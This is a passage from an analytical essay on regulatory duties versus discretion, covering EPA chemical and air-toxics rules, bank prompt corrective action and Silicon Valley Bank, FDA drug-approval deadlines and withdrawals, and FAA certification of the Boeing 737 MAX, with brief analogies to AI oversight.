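Companies can go on selling an existing chemical when EPA is late reviewing it, and people remain exposed, whereas the manufacturer of a new chemical has to wait. EPA had 571 pending submissions about new chemicals or new uses on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* (2026) notes that companies have long criticised these delays.

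The compulsory finding also seems to make officials cautious. Before 2016 EPA made a formal finding for about a fifth of new chemicals and let the others through without one. In the first half of 2026 it found only 13 chemicals or microorganisms unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. It decided that the substance in every other submission it finished reviewing "may present" such a risk, which obliges it to issue an order. Some of these chemicals are surely dangerous, but an official who has to sign a finding about a chemical with little test data has good reason to choose the finding that comes with restrictions.

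That is a drawback because a new chemical may be safer than the one it would replace. An older solvent can stay on sale for years while EPA evaluates it, and its safer substitute can be kept off the market waiting for review as a new chemical.

### Separating the duty from everything else that changed

Congress changed several things at once in 2016, so the increase in activity is not all due to the word "shall". EPA could now order tests without writing a rule for each chemical. It no longer had to prove that a restriction was the least burdensome option, and it had to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. Any of these changes might have produced more rules even if reviews had stayed optional.

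EPA had also begun to do more voluntarily. In 2012 it chose 83 chemicals for assessment, started on seven and announced 18 more for the next two years. GAO estimated that assessing all 83 would take at least ten years at that pace. If EPA had continued at that pace, it might have assessed more chemicals by now than the 22 it has evaluated under the new law. The comparison is rough, because the new evaluations have to cover a chemical's uses from manufacture to disposal, and GAO could not tell whether the earlier assessments would lead to any restrictions.

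More money is unlikely to explain the increase, because EPA's funding for the programme stayed roughly level for six years after the amendments. Congress let EPA recover up to 25 percent of its costs through fees, but EPA said its first fee rule brought in only about 13 percent of estimated costs, and that the estimate was too low. Its authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. EPA blames its missed deadlines mainly on too little staff and money. GAO agreed that these shortages mattered but also blamed poor planning, since EPA had no long-term strategy for hiring and keeping the specialists it needed.

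The best evidence that the duty made a difference is that evaluations continued under administrations with very different views of regulation. EPA finished the first ten at the end of President Trump's first term and has completed eight more since February 2025, during his second. A voluntary programme like the one of 2012 could have ended with a change of leadership.

The duty has protected the later steps less well. Since February 2025, EPA has not proposed or issued a first rule for any chemical it has evaluated, and it has been reconsidering several rules it issued in 2024. Within the limits of the Act, EPA can also still choose how strict a rule should be. Bloomberg Law's *Fewer Chemical Bans Foreseen in EPA's Coming Risk Control Rules* (2026) reports that the next rules are likely to ban fewer uses than the earlier ones.

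I think the duty to evaluate explains much of the increase in completed evaluations, while the new restrictions needed both the duty and the easier legal standard. Under the old Act, EPA already had to regulate a chemical once it found an unreasonable risk. After 2016, it also had to decide whether each chemical on its list posed such a risk, and it had a better chance of defending its decision.

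### Air toxics

The Clean Air Act went through a similar change in 1990. Under the 1970 version, EPA had to set an emission standard for any pollutant it listed as hazardous, but it largely decided what to list. The standard had to protect health with "an ample margin of safety". Officials feared that meeting this requirement for a substance that causes cancer at any dose could mean closing whole industries, so they had a strong reason not to list it. In 20 years EPA listed eight pollutants and set standards for seven.

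Congress then wrote its own list of 189 pollutants and gave EPA ten years to set standards for all the main industries that emit them. If EPA was more than 18 months late with an industry's standard, each plant had to apply for its own limits, so companies had reason to want the national standard finished. By the mid-2000s EPA had issued more than 90 standards, many of them late.

Congress again changed the legal test along with the duty. The new standards were based on what the cleanest plants already achieved, so EPA no longer had to work out a safe level for each pollutant first. The air toxics case is nevertheless stronger evidence than the chemicals case that a strict duty can deter an agency from triggering it. The old law imposed such a duty once EPA had listed a pollutant, which made EPA reluctant to list any. Congress got around the problem by making the list itself.

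Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a current case in which two environmental groups argue that EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards for every type of incinerator the law covers. Existing standards can also be relaxed for particular plants. In 2024 EPA tightened its rules on toxic emissions from petrochemical plants. Gardiner (2026) reports in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* that the Trump administration has since exempted scores of polluting facilities and is working to rewrite the rules.

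## Bank supervision: automatic action and the wrong measurement

In the environmental cases, Congress had to make an agency start looking for dangers. American bank supervisors already examined banks regularly, but during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s they let hundreds of lenders stay open despite knowing they were insolvent. Congress responded in 1991 with a law specifying what supervisors must do when a bank's capital falls below set levels.

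### Why Congress stopped trusting discretion

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as mortgages at rates fixed for decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Their capital, the amount left for the owners after debts are paid, shrank or vanished. By the end of 1979, 996 of 4,038 insured thrifts had already fallen below the minimum capital standard, according to *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992).

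Instead of enforcing the capital requirement for thrifts, regulators lowered it from 5 percent to 4 in November 1980 and to 3 in January 1982. They also changed the accounting rules so that weak thrifts could report more capital. By 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent by their own reported figures, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) cites research showing that the thrifts resolved between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average.

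Officials had several reasons to wait. They hoped interest rates would fall and revive the thrifts. The deposit insurance fund could not afford so many failures, and neither the president nor Congress would give it enough money. Closing thrifts would also have angered the industry's political allies and damaged the officials' reputations.

Leaving an insolvent thrift open is dangerous because its owners have nothing more to lose. They can make risky loans, keep the profits if the loans succeed and leave the losses to the deposit insurer if they fail. Insolvent thrifts also hurt their healthy competitors by offering high interest to attract deposits.

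DeGennaro and Thomson estimated what the delay cost by following 952 of the undercapitalised thrifts until July 1992. Dealing with all of them in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion. The 361 that regulators eventually closed as independent institutions cost $20.3 billion, discounted to 1980 values. A Congressional Budget Office study of 1,130 failed thrifts estimated that prompt closure would have saved up to $66 billion in 1990 dollars, but it excluded any thrifts that survived because of the delay.

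Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982, 68 were solvent again five years later, so officials had some reason to hope that waiting would work. Benston and Carhill's study of the years 1985 to 1989 concluded that waiting had benefited taxpayers. Kane and Yu used the same data and found that delay raised the cost on average, though not in every year. Most of the evidence suggests that waiting was a bad risk to take with taxpayers' money.

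### What the 1991 law requires

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act created a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the ratios that applied during the financial crisis. Two of them divide capital by risk-weighted assets, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital (the most reliable kind, mainly shareholders' equity) by total assets, without weighting.

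| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No corrective action |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and the regulator must monitor it and restrict its growth |
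| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | The regulator must also take at least one stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank must pass all three tests to stay in one of the top two categories. In GAO's example, a bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is only 3.5 percent. In 2015, regulators raised some of these thresholds and added another ratio.

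The regulator may waive the duty to close a bank and take a different course if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative would work better. The waiver lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised about a year after it reached that category, the regulator must close it unless the bank passes several further tests and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

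The law also contains a permissive trigger for acting earlier. A regulator that finds a bank in an unsafe condition may treat it as if it were in a lower category, whatever its ratios. When a failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general must investigate why, so supervisors know that someone will examine their decisions.

### What happened between 2007 and 2010

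The system was little used until the financial crisis. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the bottom three categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although Congress had created the system to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent at another 25 banks that failed without ever entering the bottom three categories. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' condition, losses were one to three percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, but a difference that small could have been due to chance.

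Regulators could follow the rule and still act too late, because a bank's capital falls only when it records its losses. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital, a leverage ratio of 5 percent. Property developers stop paying on $80 million of its loans, and the bank will recover half the money. Until it records the $40 million loss, it remains well capitalised. Once it does, it has $10 million in capital against $960 million in assets, a ratio of about 1 percent. It falls from the top category to the bottom in a single quarter.

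Similar cases were common. Among the 270 failed banks, 40 percent were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first entered the process, and nearly half failed within two quarters. The bad loans had been visible much earlier. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, troubled loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at their healthy peers.

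More than four in five of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked had been on a supervisors' watch list, typically for almost two years. Supervisors were free to act on these warnings but often did not. In a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last six months. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures, perhaps because supervisors had learned from the first ones.

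GAO's comparison may understate what the law achieved. It covers only banks that failed, so it misses any bank that raised capital to stay out of the lower categories, which FDIC officials said banks often do. Regulators also told GAO that the 90-day rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy political pressure to wait, and gave the FDIC time to find buyers. The law seems to have shortened the final stage of a bank's decline, which was the longest stage in the 1980s, but it did little about the stage before.

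GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on earlier signs, such as bad loans or heavy lending to one industry, but these signs can produce false alarms. As of early 2008, GAO's statistical model estimated a 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without entering the process, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. That difference is a useful warning, but if the 20 percent estimate was accurate, a rule that forced action at that level of risk would apply to about four banks that survived for every one that failed.

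### The standards that became optional

Congress had partly foreseen the problem. The 1991 law also required regulators to set standards for matters other than capital, such as management and asset quality, and to act against banks that fell short. In 1994, however, Congress let them issue these standards as guidelines instead of regulations. If a bank breaches a standard, the agency "shall" demand a plan to correct the breach if the standard is in a regulation, but only "may" demand one if it is in a guideline. The agencies issued their main standards as guidelines, and so kept the discretion to decide whether to demand a plan.

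According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Federal Reserve officials said they had never used this power to escalate a concern, and FDIC officials had used it three times since January 2018. The Fed explained that the power does not apply to the holding companies that own banks.

Regulators considered GAO's 2011 recommendation and decided not to ask Congress for new triggers. FDIC officials pointed out that the warning signs of past crises might not matter in the next one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also directed the Fed to write rules for intervening early in large bank holding companies, based on measures such as liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals). The Fed proposed the rules in 2012 but never finished them.

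### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. At the end of that year, the bank's parent company had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

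Under the accounting rules, those losses did not reduce its capital. The parent's main capital ratio was 12 percent, above the average for similar banks, and the bank itself counted as well capitalised, so no automatic duty applied. Four decades earlier, rising interest rates had caused losses at the thrifts that also went unrecorded. DeGennaro and Thomson calculated that in 1979 the unrecorded losses at the undercapitalised thrifts exceeded their capital by more than $7 billion.

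On 8 March 2023 the parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $20 billion. A rule that required action within 90 days would have been far too slow once the run began, so supervisors had to force changes before it started.

They had years to do so. GAO counted the formal criticisms that Fed examiners issued:

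| Year | Criticisms issued | On liquidity or risk management | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 2 | Rated the bank satisfactory |
| 2019 | 14 | 3 | Rated the bank satisfactory |
| 2020 | 9 | 0 | Concluded that its stress tests showed ample liquidity |
| 2021 | 19 | 6 | Found "foundational shortcomings" in its plans for a cash shortage |
| 2022 | 15 | 4 | Downgraded it in June and began an informal enforcement action |
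| 2023 | 1 | 0 | Had not finished that action when the bank failed in March |

A GAO summary that beSpacific reposted dates the start of the enforcement action to August 2022, while GAO's later report dates it to July. Either way, the action was still unfinished at least seven months later. An informal action carries no sanctions, so finishing it sooner might not have been enough.

The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also found that supervisors did not fully understand the bank's weaknesses as it grew and did too little to make the bank fix the ones they found. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. The review linked this to a policy change after 2018, when the Fed eased its rules for banks of this size and encouraged less assertive supervision.

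The Fed's written procedures allowed the delay. They list ten factors for examiners to weigh when deciding whether to escalate, including the number and seriousness of open criticisms, but do not specify how many criticisms require escalation. Officials defended this as a way to adapt to each bank. GAO asked for measurable criteria, and the Fed agreed. GAO's November 2024 follow-up, also titled *Bank Supervision*, found that the lack of enforceable standards on governance and risk management may also have delayed action.

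Signature Bank in New York had a similar history and failed two days later. The FDIC had criticised its liquidity planning in 2018, and those criticisms were still open in 2023. The FDIC took its only enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

### Rules since the failures

In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider an enforcement action whenever a serious criticism, called a matter requiring board attention, remained unresolved at the end of an examination cycle. Examiners who decided against action had to justify that in writing to regional managers, a requirement close to a reasoned waiver. GAO noted that this policy would have required examiners to consider action against Signature Bank as early as 2019, though they might still have decided against it. The FDIC planned to make escalation mandatory.

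The agencies have since moved the other way. In a December 2025 memo, the FDIC told examiners to rewrite or close existing criticisms that did not fit a new focus on material financial risks (Bloomberg Law, *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule*). In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a joint rule that took effect on 2 November. Under the rule, a practice counts as "unsafe or unsound" only if it departs from prudent standards and either has caused or is likely to cause material financial harm to the bank, or poses a material risk of loss to the insurance fund (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026).

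Examiners need similar grounds, or a violation of banking law, to issue a formal criticism. According to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026), the rule also abolishes matters requiring board attention. The 2023 safeguard can therefore continue only if the FDIC applies it to the criticisms that remain. The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026)).

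The case for the change is that examiners who write dozens of criticisms about paperwork can lose sight of the few that matter. Silicon Valley Bank had about three times as many open criticisms as comparable banks, but it still failed. Yet many of the most important warnings it received concerned stress tests and contingency plans, which examiners could have found harder to criticise under the new standard while the bank still looked profitable. The higher threshold risks repeating the fault of the capital ratios by making supervisors wait until financial harm is likely.

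The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new independent review of SVB's failure. Its preliminary report assesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026). Bowman has concluded that supervisors knew of the bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed and did not act appropriately, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). If so, supervisors needed a reason to act on what they knew, which a rule about the criticisms they may write does not give them.

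### The mortgage power of 1994

The Fed had a different kind of duty over mortgages. Under the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, it "shall prohibit" practices in mortgage lending that it "finds to be unfair, deceptive" or designed to evade the Act. The power was unusually broad because it covered every mortgage lender, including those that no federal banking agency examined.

The Fed's duty to act depended almost entirely on its own finding. If it found that lending without checking a borrower's income was unfair, it had to ban the practice. But the Act did not require the Fed to study that practice or any other, set no deadline for deciding, and gave borrowers no way to demand a decision, so the Fed did not breach its duty by making no finding.

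The Fed delayed even though it knew about abusive lending, on which it had held public hearings in 2000. In 2001 it tightened the Act's separate rules for the most expensive loans, which apply above set limits on interest and fees. Its staff expected the rules to cover as much as 38 percent of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit), up from about 12 percent. But lenders adjusted their prices to stay below the limits, and by late 2005 the rules covered only about 1 percent.

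Fed officials did not issue a broad ban, arguing that whether a practice is unfair depends on the circumstances of each loan and is better judged case by case. They also worried that an overly broad rule would cut off credit to people who could repay. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, preferred prosecuting fraud to writing new rules and doubted that examiners could police so many small lenders.

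The concern about credit was reasonable, since some loans that look risky on paper, such as those to self-employed people with irregular incomes, suit the borrower. But the Fed could have addressed it with a careful rule that required lenders to check income by some reliable method without banning loans to the self-employed. Judging case by case also works only if someone examines the cases, and the Fed did not routinely examine even the mortgage companies that belonged to the banking groups it supervised.

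The Fed finally issued broad rules in July 2008. The rules required lenders making higher-priced mortgages to verify income and assets and to consider whether the borrower could repay. Most of the rules took effect in October 2009, after subprime lending had largely collapsed.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that the Fed could have stemmed the flow of toxic mortgages by setting prudent standards. It called the Fed "the one entity empowered to do so and it did not." Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan, told the commission that this was the Fed's most severe failure in the crisis. Four of the ten commissioners dissented, and three of them pointed out that housing bubbles had also grown in countries with different rules, so weak American regulation could not be the whole explanation. That is a fair objection to blaming the crisis on the Fed,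 but it does not explain why the Fed took 14 years to decide that lenders should check whether borrowers could repay.

Congress made that decision itself in 2010, much as it had written its own list of air pollutants in 1990. The Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that a borrower can repay a mortgage, whether or not a regulator has found it unfair to lend without one.

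## Deadlines and competition: drug approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Fed could take 14 years to act on mortgage lending partly because no law set a deadline. The FDA, which approves medicines, has had deadlines for new drugs since 1992, and researchers have measured what happens to its decisions as a deadline approaches. The FDA may also choose to withdraw drugs it approved on early evidence, but for years it didn't use that power. The effect of competition is harder to measure. The best-documented case is a decision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, about the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX.

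### The review clock

Before 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and both companies and patients' groups complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, as CTV News recounts, the FDA had to approve or reject 90 percent of applications within 12 months, or within six for priority drugs, which are especially novel or may save lives. In 1997 Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months.

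According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but the renewal of its fees depends on its performance. By 2008, the fees covered about half of its spending on new drug reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

If the FDA misses a review deadline, the company still can't sell the drug without approval. The FDA can also meet the deadline by rejecting the drug. This ought to make it one of the safer kinds of deadline, since the FDA has to decide but doesn't have to approve.

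### Drugs approved at the last moment

Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would win approval. Among priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen almost twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and it moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline.

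Whether it made the decisions worse is more contentious. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. They checked whether each drug had since been withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label. One or the other had happened to 14 percent of the drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

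The FDA replied that its own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the warnings but found that the FDA had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. When Carpenter extended the data through 2007, the rates were 20 percent and 9.7 percent, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

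The corrections shrank the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold and then to about twofold. The corrected percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, four or five missed warnings could change the result considerably.

The 2012 study used 337 drugs from after 1992 and controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors give ranges of about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

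### Rushed reviews or harder drugs

Difficult applications take longer, so they may pile up near a deadline and cause more trouble later even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the drugs with others approved after a similar length of review before the deadlines existed, and reported similar results. They suspect the damage occurs in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the label's wording and may consult outside advisers. In a 2003 report by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee.

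Researchers at the FDA dispute the whole finding. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study with additional explanatory factors and what they considered cleaner data, and the relationship was no longer robust or statistically significant. In *FDA Officials*, Mezher (2017) describes another study by agency staff, which covered more than 200 drugs. Companies later withdrew 11 of them for safety reasons, and 30 later received black box warnings. Knowing how close to the deadline the FDA had approved a drug did not help predict either outcome. The officials concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee such problems from the data available before approval.

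A 2017 study of 222 drugs and biological products, whose abstract appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, found a link using a different measure. It counted several kinds of safety events after approval, which were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near the deadline (margin of error 1.19 to 3.05). Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Speed alone is therefore unlikely to be the problem, since the quickest approvals were probably the easiest ones.

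Repealing the statutory clock would not remove every last-minute rush, because a regulator can also create deadlines for itself. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64 percent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, though they knew of no rule rewarding officials for output by the end of the calendar year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in America and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. In the American and European data, drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including more deaths in the American reports. The drugs did not look more complicated than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to take advantage of the surges.

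Together, the studies make it more likely than not that drugs approved just before a deadline are somewhat less safe, perhaps by a factor of about two. They do not show that the deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner. Cohen and colleagues point out that even hasty approval could benefit the public if regulators are normally too cautious.

The FDA carried out all of these reviews, so none of this is non-use. Janet Woodcock, then the agency's head of drugs, told reporters in 2008 that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. The evidence suggests that time pressure made these compulsory reviews less careful, and the same seems to have happened when OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week.

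### The power to withdraw a drug

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug affects a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory study to test whether patients live longer or feel better. If it does not carry out the study with due diligence, or the study fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

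GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2009) found that the FDA had never used this power, although one required study had been outstanding for nearly 13 years. The FDA also had not specified what would lead it to act. Companies had completed 64 percent of the 144 studies required since 1992, according to Pharmacy Times. Some of the other 52 or so were not yet due, so the FDA could have acted in fewer cases than that.

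The FDA answered that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to write one policy for withdrawals because drugs differ so much. Fox News reported that the agency's officials had no plans to become more aggressive. They stressed that the programme had given millions of seriously ill patients earlier access to treatment.

The drug with the 13-year delay was midodrine, which treats a disabling form of low blood pressure. In August 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw it, and patients who depended on it protested. Within weeks the FDA let the drug stay on sale while companies did more studies. Midodrine may well have helped those patients, but without the missing study neither they nor the FDA could be sure. Once thousands of people relied on the drug, a threat to withdraw it was no longer very credible.

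This is a clearer example of non-use than most in AI oversight. Anyone could check whether a company had finished a study, and after 13 years the FDA almost certainly knew that this one was missing. It had no launch date to meet and no rival regulator. It held back because a withdrawal would have angered patients immediately, while the harm from leaving an unproven drug on sale was spread thinly and hard to see.

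### Makena

The FDA did sometimes act, as in November 2011, when it revoked the approval of the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer over the manufacturer's objections. Its next long dispute was over Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, which it had approved in February 2011. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that approval rested on a trial of 463 women. In 2019, a much larger confirmatory trial found no benefit.

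| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The company announced that the confirmatory trial had failed |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena |
| October 2022 | The FDA held a hearing, and its advisers voted 14 to 1 for removal |
| March 2023 | Covis Pharma, the manufacturer, offered to withdraw the drug over 21 weeks |
| 6 April 2023 | The FDA ordered it off the market at once |

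The FDA's final decision gives two grounds for the drug centre's proposal. The trial had not verified a benefit, and the remaining evidence did not show that the drug worked. Covis exercised its right to a hearing. *Makena Saga Shows How Hard it is to Remove Unproven Drug* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2023) recounts that even after the vote, Covis's lawyers argued that the trial was inconclusive and that Makena was better than nothing. Makena was the only drug approved in the United States for women with a history of premature births, Fortune (2023) reported.

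The FDA took about 19 months to propose withdrawing Makena and another 30 to complete the withdrawal. The first delay was largely the agency's own choice, while much of the second came from a procedure that protected the company. A law under which the FDA "shall" withdraw a drug after a failed trial might therefore have prevented the first delay and still left Makena on sale for the other 30 months.

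### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022 Congress rewrote the rules on accelerated approval, leaving some decisions to the FDA and making others mandatory. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must specify the conditions of any required study by the date of approval, and the company must report its progress about every six months. A company contesting a withdrawal gets a written appeal, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a period of public comment, instead of the kind of hearing Covis had.

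Withdrawing a drug remained optional. The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose confirmatory trial had suggested that it might shorten patients' lives. The agency proposed the withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, less than eight months later. The faster procedure probably explains most of the difference from Makena, though officials also had a stronger case against Pepaxto because the evidence suggested possible deaths, while the evidence on Makena showed no benefit.

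Formal withdrawals remain rare because the FDA usually asks companies to withdraw a drug first. When it asked Intercept to remove the liver drug Ocaliva in September 2025, the company agreed. According to RAPS, the FDA largely relies on companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily when trials fail. Drugs do still leave the market. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By the time of the study, 33 had gained full approval, 11 had left the market and eight still had accelerated approval.

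Some of those companies may have given in because they knew the FDA could compel them. But patients could keep taking a drug while its maker and the FDA negotiated. After 2022 a company has less to gain from stalling, so the FDA's requests should be more effective even if the agency seldom issues an order.

### Boeing's race with Airbus

Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, in December 2010. The following summer American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. It decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a quicker option, and launched the 737 MAX in August 2011.

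The new engines sat further forward and higher, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the final design, a reading from a single sensor on the outside of the plane could activate it. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down against the pilots' efforts. A Lion Air flight crashed this way in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

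Under federal law, the FAA "may" delegate certification work to private parties. Boeing paid and managed the employees who made many of the required findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA could choose which parts of the work to keep. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for certifying the MAX and eventually delegated 79. It initially kept the work that covered MCAS but later delegated that to Boeing too.

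Delegation was not negligent in itself, since the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every component of an airliner, and American flying became very safe under this system. The FAA's mistake was treating MCAS as a routine feature.

### What the FAA knew

The inspector general's reports of June 2020 and February 2021, and the final report of the House transportation committee in September 2020, establish much of what the FAA had been told:

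| Fact about the MAX | What the FAA knew at the time |
|---|---|
| MCAS could move the tail without the pilot's input | It knew, but Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system |
| In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and called the result catastrophic | Boeing did not report it |
| In 2016 Boeing let MCAS work at low speeds and move the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6 | Its flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not |
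| An alert that two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes | Boeing learned this in 2017 and told the FAA only after the first crash |

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It was selling the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required such training. The House committee published minutes of a 2013 meeting in which Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 2016 change.

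On this evidence, the FAA delegated MCAS to Boeing mainly because the engineers who made the decision lacked information. They believed MCAS was a weak system that would rarely operate. Competition affected them indirectly, by giving Boeing a motive to conceal the facts. The FAA still bears some responsibility, because its own test staff knew about the larger stabilizer movements and no procedure ensured that those engineers were told. The inspector general found that the FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

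The House committee believed that Boeing also had too much direct influence over the FAA's managers. Its best evidence is a dispute over the cables that control the MAX's rudder. FAA specialists thought the cables needed better protection from debris if an engine broke apart. Boeing objected that a redesign would be impractical so late in the programme, and FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own experts. In this case the FAA had the information and chose not to insist. The managers may have honestly judged the risk to be remote, and no accident has proved them wrong, but they accepted an argument based partly on the plane's schedule.

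Boeing employees who acted for the FAA felt the pressure more directly. In a 2016 internal survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of those who responded reported perceiving possible undue pressure.

### The months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA learned the most important facts. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

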